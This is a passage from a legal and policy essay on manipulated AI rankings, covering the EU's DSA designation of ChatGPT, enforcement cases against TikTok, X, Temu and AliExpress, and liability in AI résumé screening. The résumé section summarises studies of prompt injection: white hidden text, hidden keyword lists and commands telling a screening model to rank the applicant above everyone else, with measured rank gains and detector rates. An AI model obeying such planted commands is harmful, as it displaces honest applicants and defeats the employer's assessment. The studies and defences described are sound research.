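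OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say the duties apply from January 2027. Public reports will come later. The first services, designated in April 2023, published theirs 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first report would appear around the end of March 2028.

It is disputed how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that answers prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. It had not published its full decision by early November. Under the Act's definition, a search engine has to cover "in principle, all websites" but may present its results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that a written answer is one such format. Barata had objected earlier, as quoted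 in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search and that helping someone search differs from delivering an elaborate answer.

Stan (2026) suggests in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should now cover, for example, a request to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine reply that Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems" and that the chat function could be one. The Commission's announcement, reposted by EACCNY, also mentions powers to investigate "any related system".

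That argument is strong when the chat builds on a search. If ChatGPT searches for purifiers and the user then asks which is quietest, the second answer may rely on the same planted pages as the first. The argument is weaker when the model never searches the web. Leaving those conversations outside the designation would matter less for manipulation than for most other risks, because planted articles usually reach the model through search. False material that entered the model during training could still fall outside the designation.

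The designation doesn't settle whether OpenAI is liable for what ChatGPT writes. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have helped OpenAI claim an exemption from liability, by implying that the model's answers are other people's content.

### Which ranking rules reach a search engine

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms, including Amazon's marketplace and TikTok, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. PPC Land says that a designated search engine must also disclose its ranking parameters, but the Act treats search engines separately from online platforms. Article 27 therefore does not cover them and would not fill the gap left by a repeal of P2B.

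Article 38 requires very large search engines that use a recommender system to offer at least one version that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone wants. However, the Act defines a recommender system as something that an online platform uses, which does not clearly cover search engines. A court would probably still apply Article 38 to search rankings, because its reference to search engines would otherwise have no effect.

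A ranking without profiling does little to protect shoppers from planted articles, which can distort results for any user. It is more useful to investigators, because it removes one reason the same question can give different answers when repeated.

Very large services must also keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. This will apply to ChatGPT, which began carrying advertisements in Europe in August 2026. The purifier agency's articles would not be in the archive because nobody paid OpenAI to show them. A company could still use the archive to check whether a competitor's sudden prominence came from advertising.

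### Bots and the Romanian election

The Commission has come closest to enforcing Article 34(2) in its case against TikTok over Romania's presidential election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which the independent candidate Călin Georgescu had won. Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents about large disinformation campaigns on TikTok that bot networks had allegedly amplified, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

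The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, partly to examine whether it had dealt properly with the risk of coordinated, inauthentic manipulation of its recommender system. Bots that watch and share a video make it look popular, as bought clicks and reviews do for a product, and the recommender may then show it to real users.

Nearly two years later, the Commission had still not decided that question. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that it was asking TikTok for extensive information and evidence. TikTok had reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024. The removals show that TikTok was looking for manipulation, but not how much it missed. In a separate matter, the Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that TikTok's feed harms vulnerable users by repeatedly showing them similar distressing videos. *Commission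 preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* attributes that harm to TikTok's own design.

The cases against X also involve both outside manipulators and X's own design. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy the blue check mark, which appeared to show that an account was verified. A manipulator could pay X to make a fake account look more trustworthy. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, and widened its existing case to cover X's recommender system, including X's plan to base that system on Grok. The Commission had listed no findings on these points by 6 November.

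### Why the Temu and AliExpress risk reports failed

The Commission has completed two cases about the quality of a shopping service's risk assessment. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 report relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence from its own service. A very high percentage of the chargers selected in test purchases for the Commission failed basic safety tests, which showed that Temu had seriously underestimated how often shoppers would encounter illegal products. Temu had also not properly examined whether its recommender system and influencer promotion programmes helped such products spread.

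The AliExpress fine of €550 million followed in July. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* gives the Commission's reasons. AliExpress measured its defences with a single figure that did not show whether removed products reappeared in a similar form. Many illegal products remained online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and its systems recommended or advertised many before removing them. Some sellers deliberately listed goods in the wrong category to get more lenient checks. The Commission also recognised the harm to honest businesses, which had to compete with counterfeiters that spent nothing on design or safety testing.

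Both decisions can guide an assessment of manipulated rankings. A search engine would repeat Temu's mistake if it cited published studies of hidden instructions but never tested its own answers. It would repeat AliExpress's mistake if it reported only how many spam pages it had removed, because an agency can replace those pages within hours.

The comparison has limits. Temu and AliExpress were spreading illegal products, whereas the manipulated purifier may be lawful but mediocre. The sellers who chose false categories were evading product checks, not trying to rank higher. AliExpress also plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

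| Service | Issue closest to manipulated rankings | Proceedings opened | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Bots and coordinated accounts in the Romanian election | December 2024 | Commission still gathering evidence in October 2026 |
| X | Recommender system and Grok | December 2023, widened January 2026 | Open; €120 million fine on other points |
| Temu | Weak risk assessment, including recommender effects | October 2024 | €200 million fine; Commission accepted its action plan in October 2026 |
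| AliExpress | Sellers evading checks, recommender spreading illegal goods | March 2024 | €550 million fine; appeal planned |
| Booking.com | Fake listings and possibly unlabelled paid placements | October 2026 | Investigation just begun |

The Commission is investigating Booking.com over listings for properties that don't exist and listings that rank higher because their owners pay more commission, according to Xinhua's *EU opens probe into Booking.com over scams, advertising transparency* (2026). It may therefore have to separate the harm caused by outsiders from the harm caused by Booking.com selling higher rankings.

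Enforcement is slow. An investigation typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog. Temu's took 19 months from opening to fine, but AliExpress's took 28. An agency could run many short manipulation campaigns in that time.

### Is a rigged recommendation a systemic risk?

In the example, the purifier manipulation costs shoppers €60,000 a month. That loss is serious enough for a consumer association to pursue, but it is not obviously a threat to society.

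One argument for treating a rigged recommendation as a private loss is that Article 34 covers only "systemic" risks. Almost any bad purchase affects consumer protection, so the word would exclude very little if every rigged recommendation counted. Consumer and unfair-competition law already cover fake tests and reviews. Article 34 also requires services to consider the severity and probability of each risk, and they have limited staff. A search engine that assigns investigators to rigged purifier recommendations may have fewer to work on election bots or fake medical advice.

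In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Rachel Griffin calls the Act's categories of systemic risk broad and ambiguous, and they don't specify whether commercial manipulation counts. She notes a strong consensus that disinformation is a key systemic risk, although Articles 34 and 35 never mention it. Regulators could come to treat commercial manipulation the same way, but so far they have concentrated on elections, minors and illegal goods.

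The opposing argument is that manipulation can be repeated at scale. An agency that gets one purifier recommended can use the same method for kettles, boilers and health supplements, and its competitors can copy it. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users asks one shopping question a month and manipulators alter 1% of the answers. If 5% of the people who receive altered answers buy the product and lose €30 each, their losses total about €2.4 million a month. If only 0.1% of answers are altered, the total is about €240,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share of altered answers, which is a good reason to make the company measure it.

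A November 2025 ruling by the EU's General Court gives this side some support. Amazon had challenged its designation partly on the ground that marketplaces do not pose systemic risks. The court rejected that argument and held that lawmakers could reasonably conclude that marketplaces with more than 45 million users do pose such risks, including to consumer protection. It did not consider manipulated rankings.

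A single rigged purifier recommendation is therefore best seen as a private loss, whereas a manipulation method that works across many products is best seen as a systemic risk. False claims about medicines or dangerous goods deserve attention at a smaller scale because the harm to each person can be severe. On this view, the purifier manufacturer can't demand that a very large online search engine mention its case in the risk report. But if planted pages regularly determine the search engine's shopping answers, a risk report that omits them is inadequate.

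### What smaller services have to do

The shop in the purifier example probably has far fewer than 45 million EU users, so Articles 34 to 42 of the DSA don't require it to assess the risk of manipulation, hire an auditor or give researchers access to data. Peers (2026) distinguishes these obligations from the DSA's general rules for online platforms, which it describes as applying regardless of size. That is broadly right, but most of the general rules exempt businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover.

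If the shop is larger than that and lets other sellers use its site, Article 27 requires it to explain how its recommender works. Article 16 requires every hosting service, however small, to have a system for reporting illegal content and to handle reports promptly and carefully. The manufacturer can use that system to report fake reviews on the product page. It is less useful against articles on other websites, because the shop does not host them and can only stop its assistant from using them.

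The threshold makes sense because a yearly audit could cost a small shop more than its assistant brings in. But manipulators may prefer to target a medium-sized shop with valuable customers and no duty to test its assistant. If the shop licenses its search from a VLOSE, the supplier's precautions could protect it indirectly, but they would not cover the shop's own reviews and product descriptions.

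### Compensation under Article 54

Article 54 gives a service's users the right to seek compensation from it for losses caused by its breach of the DSA. They must bring the claim under national law and establish four things.

The claimant must be a "recipient of the service", which means someone who uses it, for instance to find information or make it accessible. Shoppers qualify, as do manufacturers that sell through a marketplace. A manufacturer whose website a search engine has only indexed has a weaker case for qualifying, because the Act's preamble says that owners of indexed websites are not active recipients. However, that passage is about counting users, and a court might read Article 54 more generously.

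Next, the service must have broken one of its own duties under the Act. A manipulated answer does not prove a breach, because even a careful service will sometimes be fooled. The claimant needs evidence that the service did not assess the risk properly, ignored what it found or failed to deal with a report. A Commission decision would help considerably, since Article 82 prevents national courts from contradicting it. Without one, the claimant has to start from a redacted published report.

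The breach must also have caused the loss. Suppose the shop is a very large platform that neglected its risk assessment, and the manufacturer loses €20,000 a month to the manipulation. The manufacturer can claim only the part of that loss it can show a proper assessment would have prevented. If the shop would have found the weakness and adopted a filter that prevented 40% of the lost sales, the breach caused €8,000 of the monthly loss. The service would argue that no available filter catches believable articles, in which case the breach may have caused none of the loss.

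Finally, the duty must be one that individuals can enforce. A service would argue that Articles 34 and 35 protect the public as a whole and leave services too much discretion for a court to derive private rights from them. The claimant would answer that Article 54 covers breaches of the service's obligations under the Act and makes no exception for Articles 34 and 35. Civil courts have enforced the Act's more precise duties. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed that is not based on profiling. But that order required a change to the service, and no court appears to have awarded compensation for a poor risk assessment.

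For most claimants, a breach of Article 16 will be easier to prove. If the manufacturer sells through the shop, reports a fake review with evidence and gets no response for three months, the duty, the breach and the date are clear. The manufacturer still has to separate the loss caused by the review from the loss caused by the planted articles.

### Rules against the operator's own favouritism

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a separate EU law for "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and customers. Article 6(5) prohibits them from ranking their own products above similar products from others and requires their ranking conditions to be fair and non-discriminatory. In March 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Google had favoured its own shopping, travel and other services in search results.

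A gatekeeper favoring its own products is a different problem from outsiders manipulating its ranker. A gatekeeper could treat its own products the same as everyone else's and still have a ranker that is equally easy for any agency to manipulate. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) becomes relevant if Google protects its own services from manipulation but leaves competitors exposed, or if it uses spam enforcement to lower competitors' rankings.

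The Digital Markets Act (DMA) does not yet apply to ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation is no longer far-fetched now that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, though OpenAI would have to meet further tests. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision under the DMA makes chatbots with search eligible for Google's search data if they meet the law's definition of a search engine.

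In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed a fair-ranking requirement that would cover AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary results. Google would have to rank fairly and give businesses an effective way to raise problems. The requirement would most help businesses that Google had wrongly demoted as spam. A business pushed down by someone else's manipulation could also complain, but it would have to argue that Google's failure to stop the manipulation makes Google's own ranking unfair.

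### How to judge a risk report

Two civil-society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, have examined how services' published reports deal with public debate and elections. In the first round of reports, they found a lack of data on whether the services' measures worked. The benchmarks in their *From First to Second Iteration* include whether anyone can tell how much effect a measure has, and whether a report covers risks from the service's own structure or only from its misuse by others. Both benchmarks help in judging how a report deals with manipulated rankings, and most of the other questions to ask of a report come from the Temu and AliExpress decisions.

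| Question | Adequate answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which tricks did the service examine? | Planted articles, fake reviews and hidden instructions, each assessed separately | One paragraph on "inauthentic behaviour" |
| Did it test its own ranker? | Test pages in the live service, with dates and model versions | Only outside studies or general industry data |
| How common is manipulation? | The share of sampled answers that relied on planted material, with a margin of error | The number of pages or accounts removed |
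| Does its own design contribute? | An analysis of how popularity signals, cutoffs and AI answers reward manipulators | All the blame on "bad actors" |
| Do the defences work? | Success rates before and after, including for reworded attacks | A list of policies and tools |
| Do they hurt honest businesses? | False alarms, appeals and corrections | No mention of wrongful demotion |
| What happens to complaints? | Numbers, response times and results | A link to a contact form |
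| Does the report cover everything that ranks? | Search, follow-up chat, shopping features and new launches | Only the traditional list of links |

The most important parts are the tests and the estimate of how common manipulation is, because the other answers are hard to judge without them. A sample of 1,000 answers would be too small if manipulation is rare. If 10 of them were manipulated, the estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 1.6%, even if the reviewers recognised every planted source. With 10,000 answers and the same rate, the range narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The report should also include how the reviewers decided that a source was planted, since they are most likely to miss believable fakes.

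A service may reasonably withhold the exact text of a successful attack, but it has much less reason to withhold the success rate, the number of complaints or its response time. If those figures are missing, a user can complain under Article 53 to the national regulator, which can pass the matter to the Commission. The complaint will probably not lead to proceedings. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator turned only 1.3% of complaints into proceedings in its first full year. A complaint that includes dated answers, copies of the planted pages and the passage of the risk report they contradict would give the regulator more evidence than a general allegation that the ranking is unfair.

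## When the ranker sorts job applicants

An employer that screens applications with an AI ranker is an operator too, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require it to test its tool for manipulation. The ranker sorts people instead of products, and a lower position can deprive someone of a livelihood. Unlike a shop, the employer uses the ranking itself, so it suffers if manipulation leads it to interview weaker candidates. Manipulation is also harder to challenge in hiring, because a rejected applicant sees at most a rejection, while a purifier manufacturer can question a shop's assistant and see which machine comes first.

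EU law does little to help applicants find out more. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But a court may count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as a sign of discrimination.

### Hidden text in résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence of how often applicants hide text in their résumés to manipulate screening. They searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ for text that software extracts but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Their detector checks each passage's size, colour and visibility, then uses a language model to judge whether anything suspicious is an attempt at manipulation. It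 flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in late 2025.

Zhang and colleagues treat 1% as a lower bound, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Their manual check found that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, often caused by decorative text or leftover watermarks. They also inspected 100 résumés that had passed and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, the detector could be missing it in up to about 3% of résumés.

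More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden content such as lists of skills, with no command to the model. This is an old trick for fooling keyword searches. Two ready-made filters for hidden instructions caught only 5% and 7% of a test set of manipulated résumés. A hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a résumé, so a filter has to check whether a person could see it. The study counts attempts but does not show how many led to an interview.

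*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding one sentence to a résumé changes its ranking. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 each ranked ten invented résumés for an IT support job. When all ten applicants had five years' experience, a sentence of empty praise raised a résumé by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek and 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. A command to rate the applicant above everyone else raised it by 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

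They then gave half the applicants ten years' experience. Adding a command to a less experienced applicant's résumé raised that applicant by 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. If the model would otherwise have ranked all the experienced applicants first, the others would have averaged eighth place, so with DeepSeek the command moved a weaker applicant almost to the top.

With ten equal applicants, DeepSeek gave manipulators almost no advantage once about eight of the ten used the trick. The trick works best when few applicants use it. If only about 1% do, a manipulator competes almost entirely against honest applicants. Baxi and colleagues tested one job and two models, without human reviewers, so their figures are a poor guide to success rates in real hiring.

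The approach in *ResumeShield* (2026) is to keep applicants' text separate from the model's instructions. This would stop commands in a résumé, but hidden keywords would still work because the model judges them as part of the résumé. An employer can deal with both by giving the ranker only the text that a person would see on the page.

Applicants can also gain an advantage without hiding anything. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines how language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves. An applicant who happens to polish a résumé with the employer's model benefits from this bias without deceiving anyone, so any complaint belongs with the employer or the vendor that supplies the screening tool.

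### What the applicant risks

An employer that finds hidden text in a résumé can reject the application. If it has already made an offer and the résumé contains false qualifications, an English employer can usually cancel the contract for misrepresentation, and a German one for deliberate deception. Most US employers can dismiss the person without giving a reason.

Lying in a job application can also be a crime. Jon Andrewes invented degrees and experience to become head of an English hospice, and held that and other posts for more than a decade before pleading guilty. In *R v Andrewes* (2022), the UK Supreme Court restored an order for him to pay £96,737. The court calculated his gain as the difference between his salary and what he would have earned honestly.

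After hiring an applicant, an employer will find it harder to punish them for hidden text that contains no false claims. An applicant who has every skill on a hidden list has not lied about them, and text that only gives the ranker a command makes no factual claim. The employer would have to argue that the applicant concealed how they reached the interview, and the applicant could answer that the interviewers then judged them in person. No court appears to have decided this. Employers can avoid the argument by asking applicants to declare that their documents contain no hidden text, because a false declaration is an ordinary misrepresentation.

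In the United States, an applicant who manipulates the ranker can also weaken their legal rights. The Supreme Court held in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) that an employee who proves discrimination generally can't get the job back if the employer later discovers misconduct that would have led to dismissal, and that back pay normally stops on the date of that discovery.

Displaced applicants have little hope of successfully suing the manipulator, because the manipulator lied to the employer, not to them, and unfair-competition law governs businesses rather than job seekers.

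### What the employer owes the others

A private employer generally has no duty to choose the best applicant, so it does not break the law merely because an applicant used a résumé to fool its software. Some public employers have stricter duties. Germany's constitution requires public appointments to be based on aptitude, qualifications and performance, so a candidate who is passed over can challenge the selection.

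A displaced applicant would usually have to rely on discrimination law to bring a claim against a private employer. An employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. This is called disparate impact in US law. Manipulation could have this effect if, for example, younger applicants hide keywords more often than older ones and the ranker counts those keywords. The ranker would then favour younger applicants, whatever the employer intended. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of manipulation varies with applicants' demographics.

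The claimant would still need figures for each group, and the employer holds those figures. Two US appeals courts have also held that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let outside applicants bring disparate-impact claims. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department argued in June 2026 that federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main law against job discrimination. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that they would keep enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine.

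Employers can't easily argue that checking résumés for manipulation is too burdensome. The detector used by Zhang and colleagues takes 1.35 seconds and costs about $0.0001 per résumé, so an employer could check 400 applications in nine minutes for four cents. But someone has to read the flagged passage before the employer rejects an applicant, because about one in seven flagged applicants has done nothing wrong.

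### The vendor as the employer's agent

The leading case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in a California federal court in February 2023. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, age, disability and sex, but they have not yet proved it.

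Workday did not employ anyone in the case, so the plaintiffs had to explain why discrimination law should apply to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet program, as Strydom (2026) describes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that made the program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others, which employers traditionally do themselves.

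In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together if Workday's AI had handled their applications. Applicants screened only by an employer's own criteria can't join. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also let the plaintiffs argue that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

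The plaintiffs have had less success in getting evidence. In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. It confirmed that decision in July because Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening the customers' accounts. Workday can also keep its bias tests of one tool secret because its lawyers used them to give legal advice.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Workday added that 112 employers had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both. The court will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

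The spreadsheet comparison suggests a way to divide responsibility for manipulated résumés. If applicants use hidden keywords to pass a filter the employer set, the employer has done the screening. If the vendor's model follows a hidden command in a résumé, the vendor's tool has made the selection. Either way, *Mobley* helps only applicants who can show discrimination, and most people who lose a place because of another applicant's hidden text can't.

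### Is a match score a credit report?

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, argue that Eightfold's scores for job applicants are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law. Their case doesn't depend on discrimination. Eightfold scores how well an applicant fits a job by combining résumés with public professional information, employers' data and its own data. Managers may never look at low-scoring applicants, according to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026).

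The FCRA's definition of a consumer report is broad enough that AI screening scores could plausibly qualify. Fisher Phillips explains in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* that it includes communications from a reporting agency about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that an employer uses to judge eligibility for a job. If the scores do qualify, applicants would be entitled to written notice beforehand and a chance to dispute errors. According to National Law Review, they could recover $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proving that the score was biased.

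In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs say that Eightfold also collects data from social media profiles, which would make it look more like a credit agency. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published by early December.

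If the plaintiffs win, a displaced applicant could learn that a score existed and correct errors in it. That would only partly solve the problem, because the false information may be in a competitor's file rather than the applicant's own.

### When the maker of a score makes the decision

European data protection law can reach the vendor more directly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, for instance for explicit consent, but they require safeguards such as a right to have a human review the decision.

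In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, even though it knew how the score worked, and the bank might be unable to explain it.

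The same reasoning can apply to hiring. If an employer automatically rejects every applicant the vendor's tool scores below 70, the vendor may have made the decision by calculating the score. A recruiter who reads every résumé and treats the score as one factor among several draws on it less strongly. The vendor's role is harder to determine. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but a hiring vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions, which leaves the employer with most of the duties. A vendor that builds its own profiles of applicants and sells the scores is more like SCHUFA.

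In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An applicant could use this right to learn why they scored 64, but not to read the résumé of someone who scored 91. The UK now allows more automated decisions than the EU, but still requires safeguards, including human review on request.

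### The AI Act and its postponed dates

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk. *Article 15* of the Act requires such a system to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. The vendor must build in this protection, including measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The Act sets separate duties for companies that build general-purpose models.

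An employer that invites applicants to upload a résumé authorises them to apply for the job, not to control the ranker, though a vendor could argue that the invitation makes them authorised users. Hidden commands fit Article 15 well, and hidden keywords probably do too, since they exploit the difference between what the software extracts and what a person sees. An invented degree in ordinary type exploits no flaw in the software, so the employer has to catch it by checking references.

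Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses the system, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to their rights. A recruiter who approves the top 20 applicants without opening the other 380 applications is probably not providing the oversight the Act intends.

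None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. Tools already on the market by the new date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Once the duties apply, vendors and employers that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives rejected applicants no right to compensation.

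### State and city rules in the United States

Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the earlier duty of reasonable care. That duty would have been the most useful provision against a vendor that ignored manipulation.

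Colorado's AI law will let job applicants who receive an adverse decision correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Applicants can't sue under the law because only the attorney general can enforce it, which EPIC criticises in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Penalties are up to $20,000 per violation. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that the law voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of AI tools.

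New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual independent bias audit since July 2023, along with ten business days' notice to candidates. Mills reports that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", and that the city has since issued its first real fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. A tool could pass even if it follows every hidden command it receives, as long as the people who hide them are evenly spread across those groups.

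According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims. They therefore can't excuse a choice by saying that the software made it.

### What 400 applicants lose

Suppose 400 people apply for one job and the employer's ranker picks 20 for interview. Eight applicants have hidden text in their résumés, and all eight are picked. If everyone had an equal chance without the hidden text, each applicant's chance would be 5% (20/400). Instead, the 392 honest applicants compete for the remaining 12 places, so each one's chance falls by nearly two-fifths, to about 3.1% (12/392).

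A ranker doesn't choose by lottery, so the loss is less evenly spread. If none of the eight would have been selected without manipulation, eight of the 380 rejected applicants lost an interview and the other 372 lost nothing. A rejected applicant who knows only these totals has a 2.1% chance (8/380) of having lost an interview. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so that applicant can't prove even the loss of an interview.

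The employer could rerun the ranking without the hidden text. Suppose the top 20 applicants get interviews, and two rejected applicants, Anna and Ben, never reach the top 20 when the hidden text is included. Without it, Anna does in 80% of the runs and Ben in 40%. Anna can then prove that she would probably have been interviewed, but neither can prove that they would have been hired. With 20 candidates of equal merit, even a guaranteed interview would give each of them only a 5% chance of the job.

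Some courts compensate people for losing the chance itself. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress had become one of 50 finalists in a contest for 12 theatre engagements, but the organiser failed to give her a proper opportunity to attend the final interview. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100, although nobody could know whether she would have won.

If the job is worth €20,000 more to Anna and Ben than their alternatives, an interview is worth 5% of that, or €1,000. Anna's lost chance is worth €800 and Ben's €400. A court that demands proof of the final result would award them nothing.

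English tribunals reduce compensation for discrimination in the same way, according to the applicant's chance of getting the job, and French courts also recognise lost chances. In the United States, *Bishop v. Gainer* (2001) approved the method for police officers who had missed promotions, but courts don't apply it everywhere. German law generally doesn't compensate a lost chance as such, but it gives victims of hiring discrimination up to three months' pay even if they would not have got the job. That would usually be far more than Anna's €800. The EU Court of Justice held in *Draehmpaehl* (1997) that the employer has to prove that the applicant would have been rejected anyway, because the employer has all the applications.

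A claimant must show that someone breached a duty before a court can use this method to calculate damages. The organiser in *Chaplin* had a contract with the contestants, but a private employer in the example has promised applicants nothing and may not have discriminated. Anna's best claim in the EU would be that the employer let software reject her without the safeguards in the GDPR, and that a human reviewer would have noticed the hidden text. No court appears to have awarded damages on that basis.

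Good interviewers can protect the employer without helping Anna. If they reject all eight manipulators, each of the 12 honest candidates has a 1 in 12 chance of getting the job instead of 1 in 20. The combined increase in their chances equals the combined chances lost by the eight displaced applicants.

### Whom does the applicant wrong?

Employers seldom explain how their software ranks people, and it may reject a qualified applicant over a missing keyword. An applicant could argue that an employer that won't read résumés can't complain when people write them for the software. This argument is persuasive if the text is true and visible. An applicant who copies the advertisement's terms into an ordinary list of skills includes the keywords the software matches, and an interviewer can still ask about every item. The argument is weaker if the applicant hides the list, because the same words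 would have worked if they were visible. False qualifications wrong the employer however bad its software is. So does an instruction to the software to rank the applicant highly, because it replaces the employer's assessment with the applicant's own.

The manipulator also takes the interview from another applicant, who faced the same opaque software and did not choose it. Even if the employer's behaviour excused deceiving the employer, it would not excuse harming that applicant. Nobody owns an interview place, and a professional résumé writer displaces people too, but competitors can hire a writer or improve their own résumés within the same rules, and the employer can still judge the result. Using hidden text to restore equality might be excusable if most applicants did it, but the evidence from hireEZ suggests that very few do.

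The hardest case is an applicant whom the software marks down for an employment gap caused by illness. Hidden text that only cancelled that penalty would arguably wrong neither the employer nor the applicants who benefited from the discrimination. But the applicant can't see how large the penalty is, and a command to rank them first may also put them above people who would have beaten them fairly.

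An applicant who hides lies or commands in a résumé usually wrongs both the employer and the other applicants. The other applicants have the stronger grievance, because the employer chose the software and could have checked the résumés for a few cents. But the employer can withdraw the offer or dismiss the manipulator, while an applicant who lost an interview usually has no claim against the manipulator.

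## Claims against the model provider

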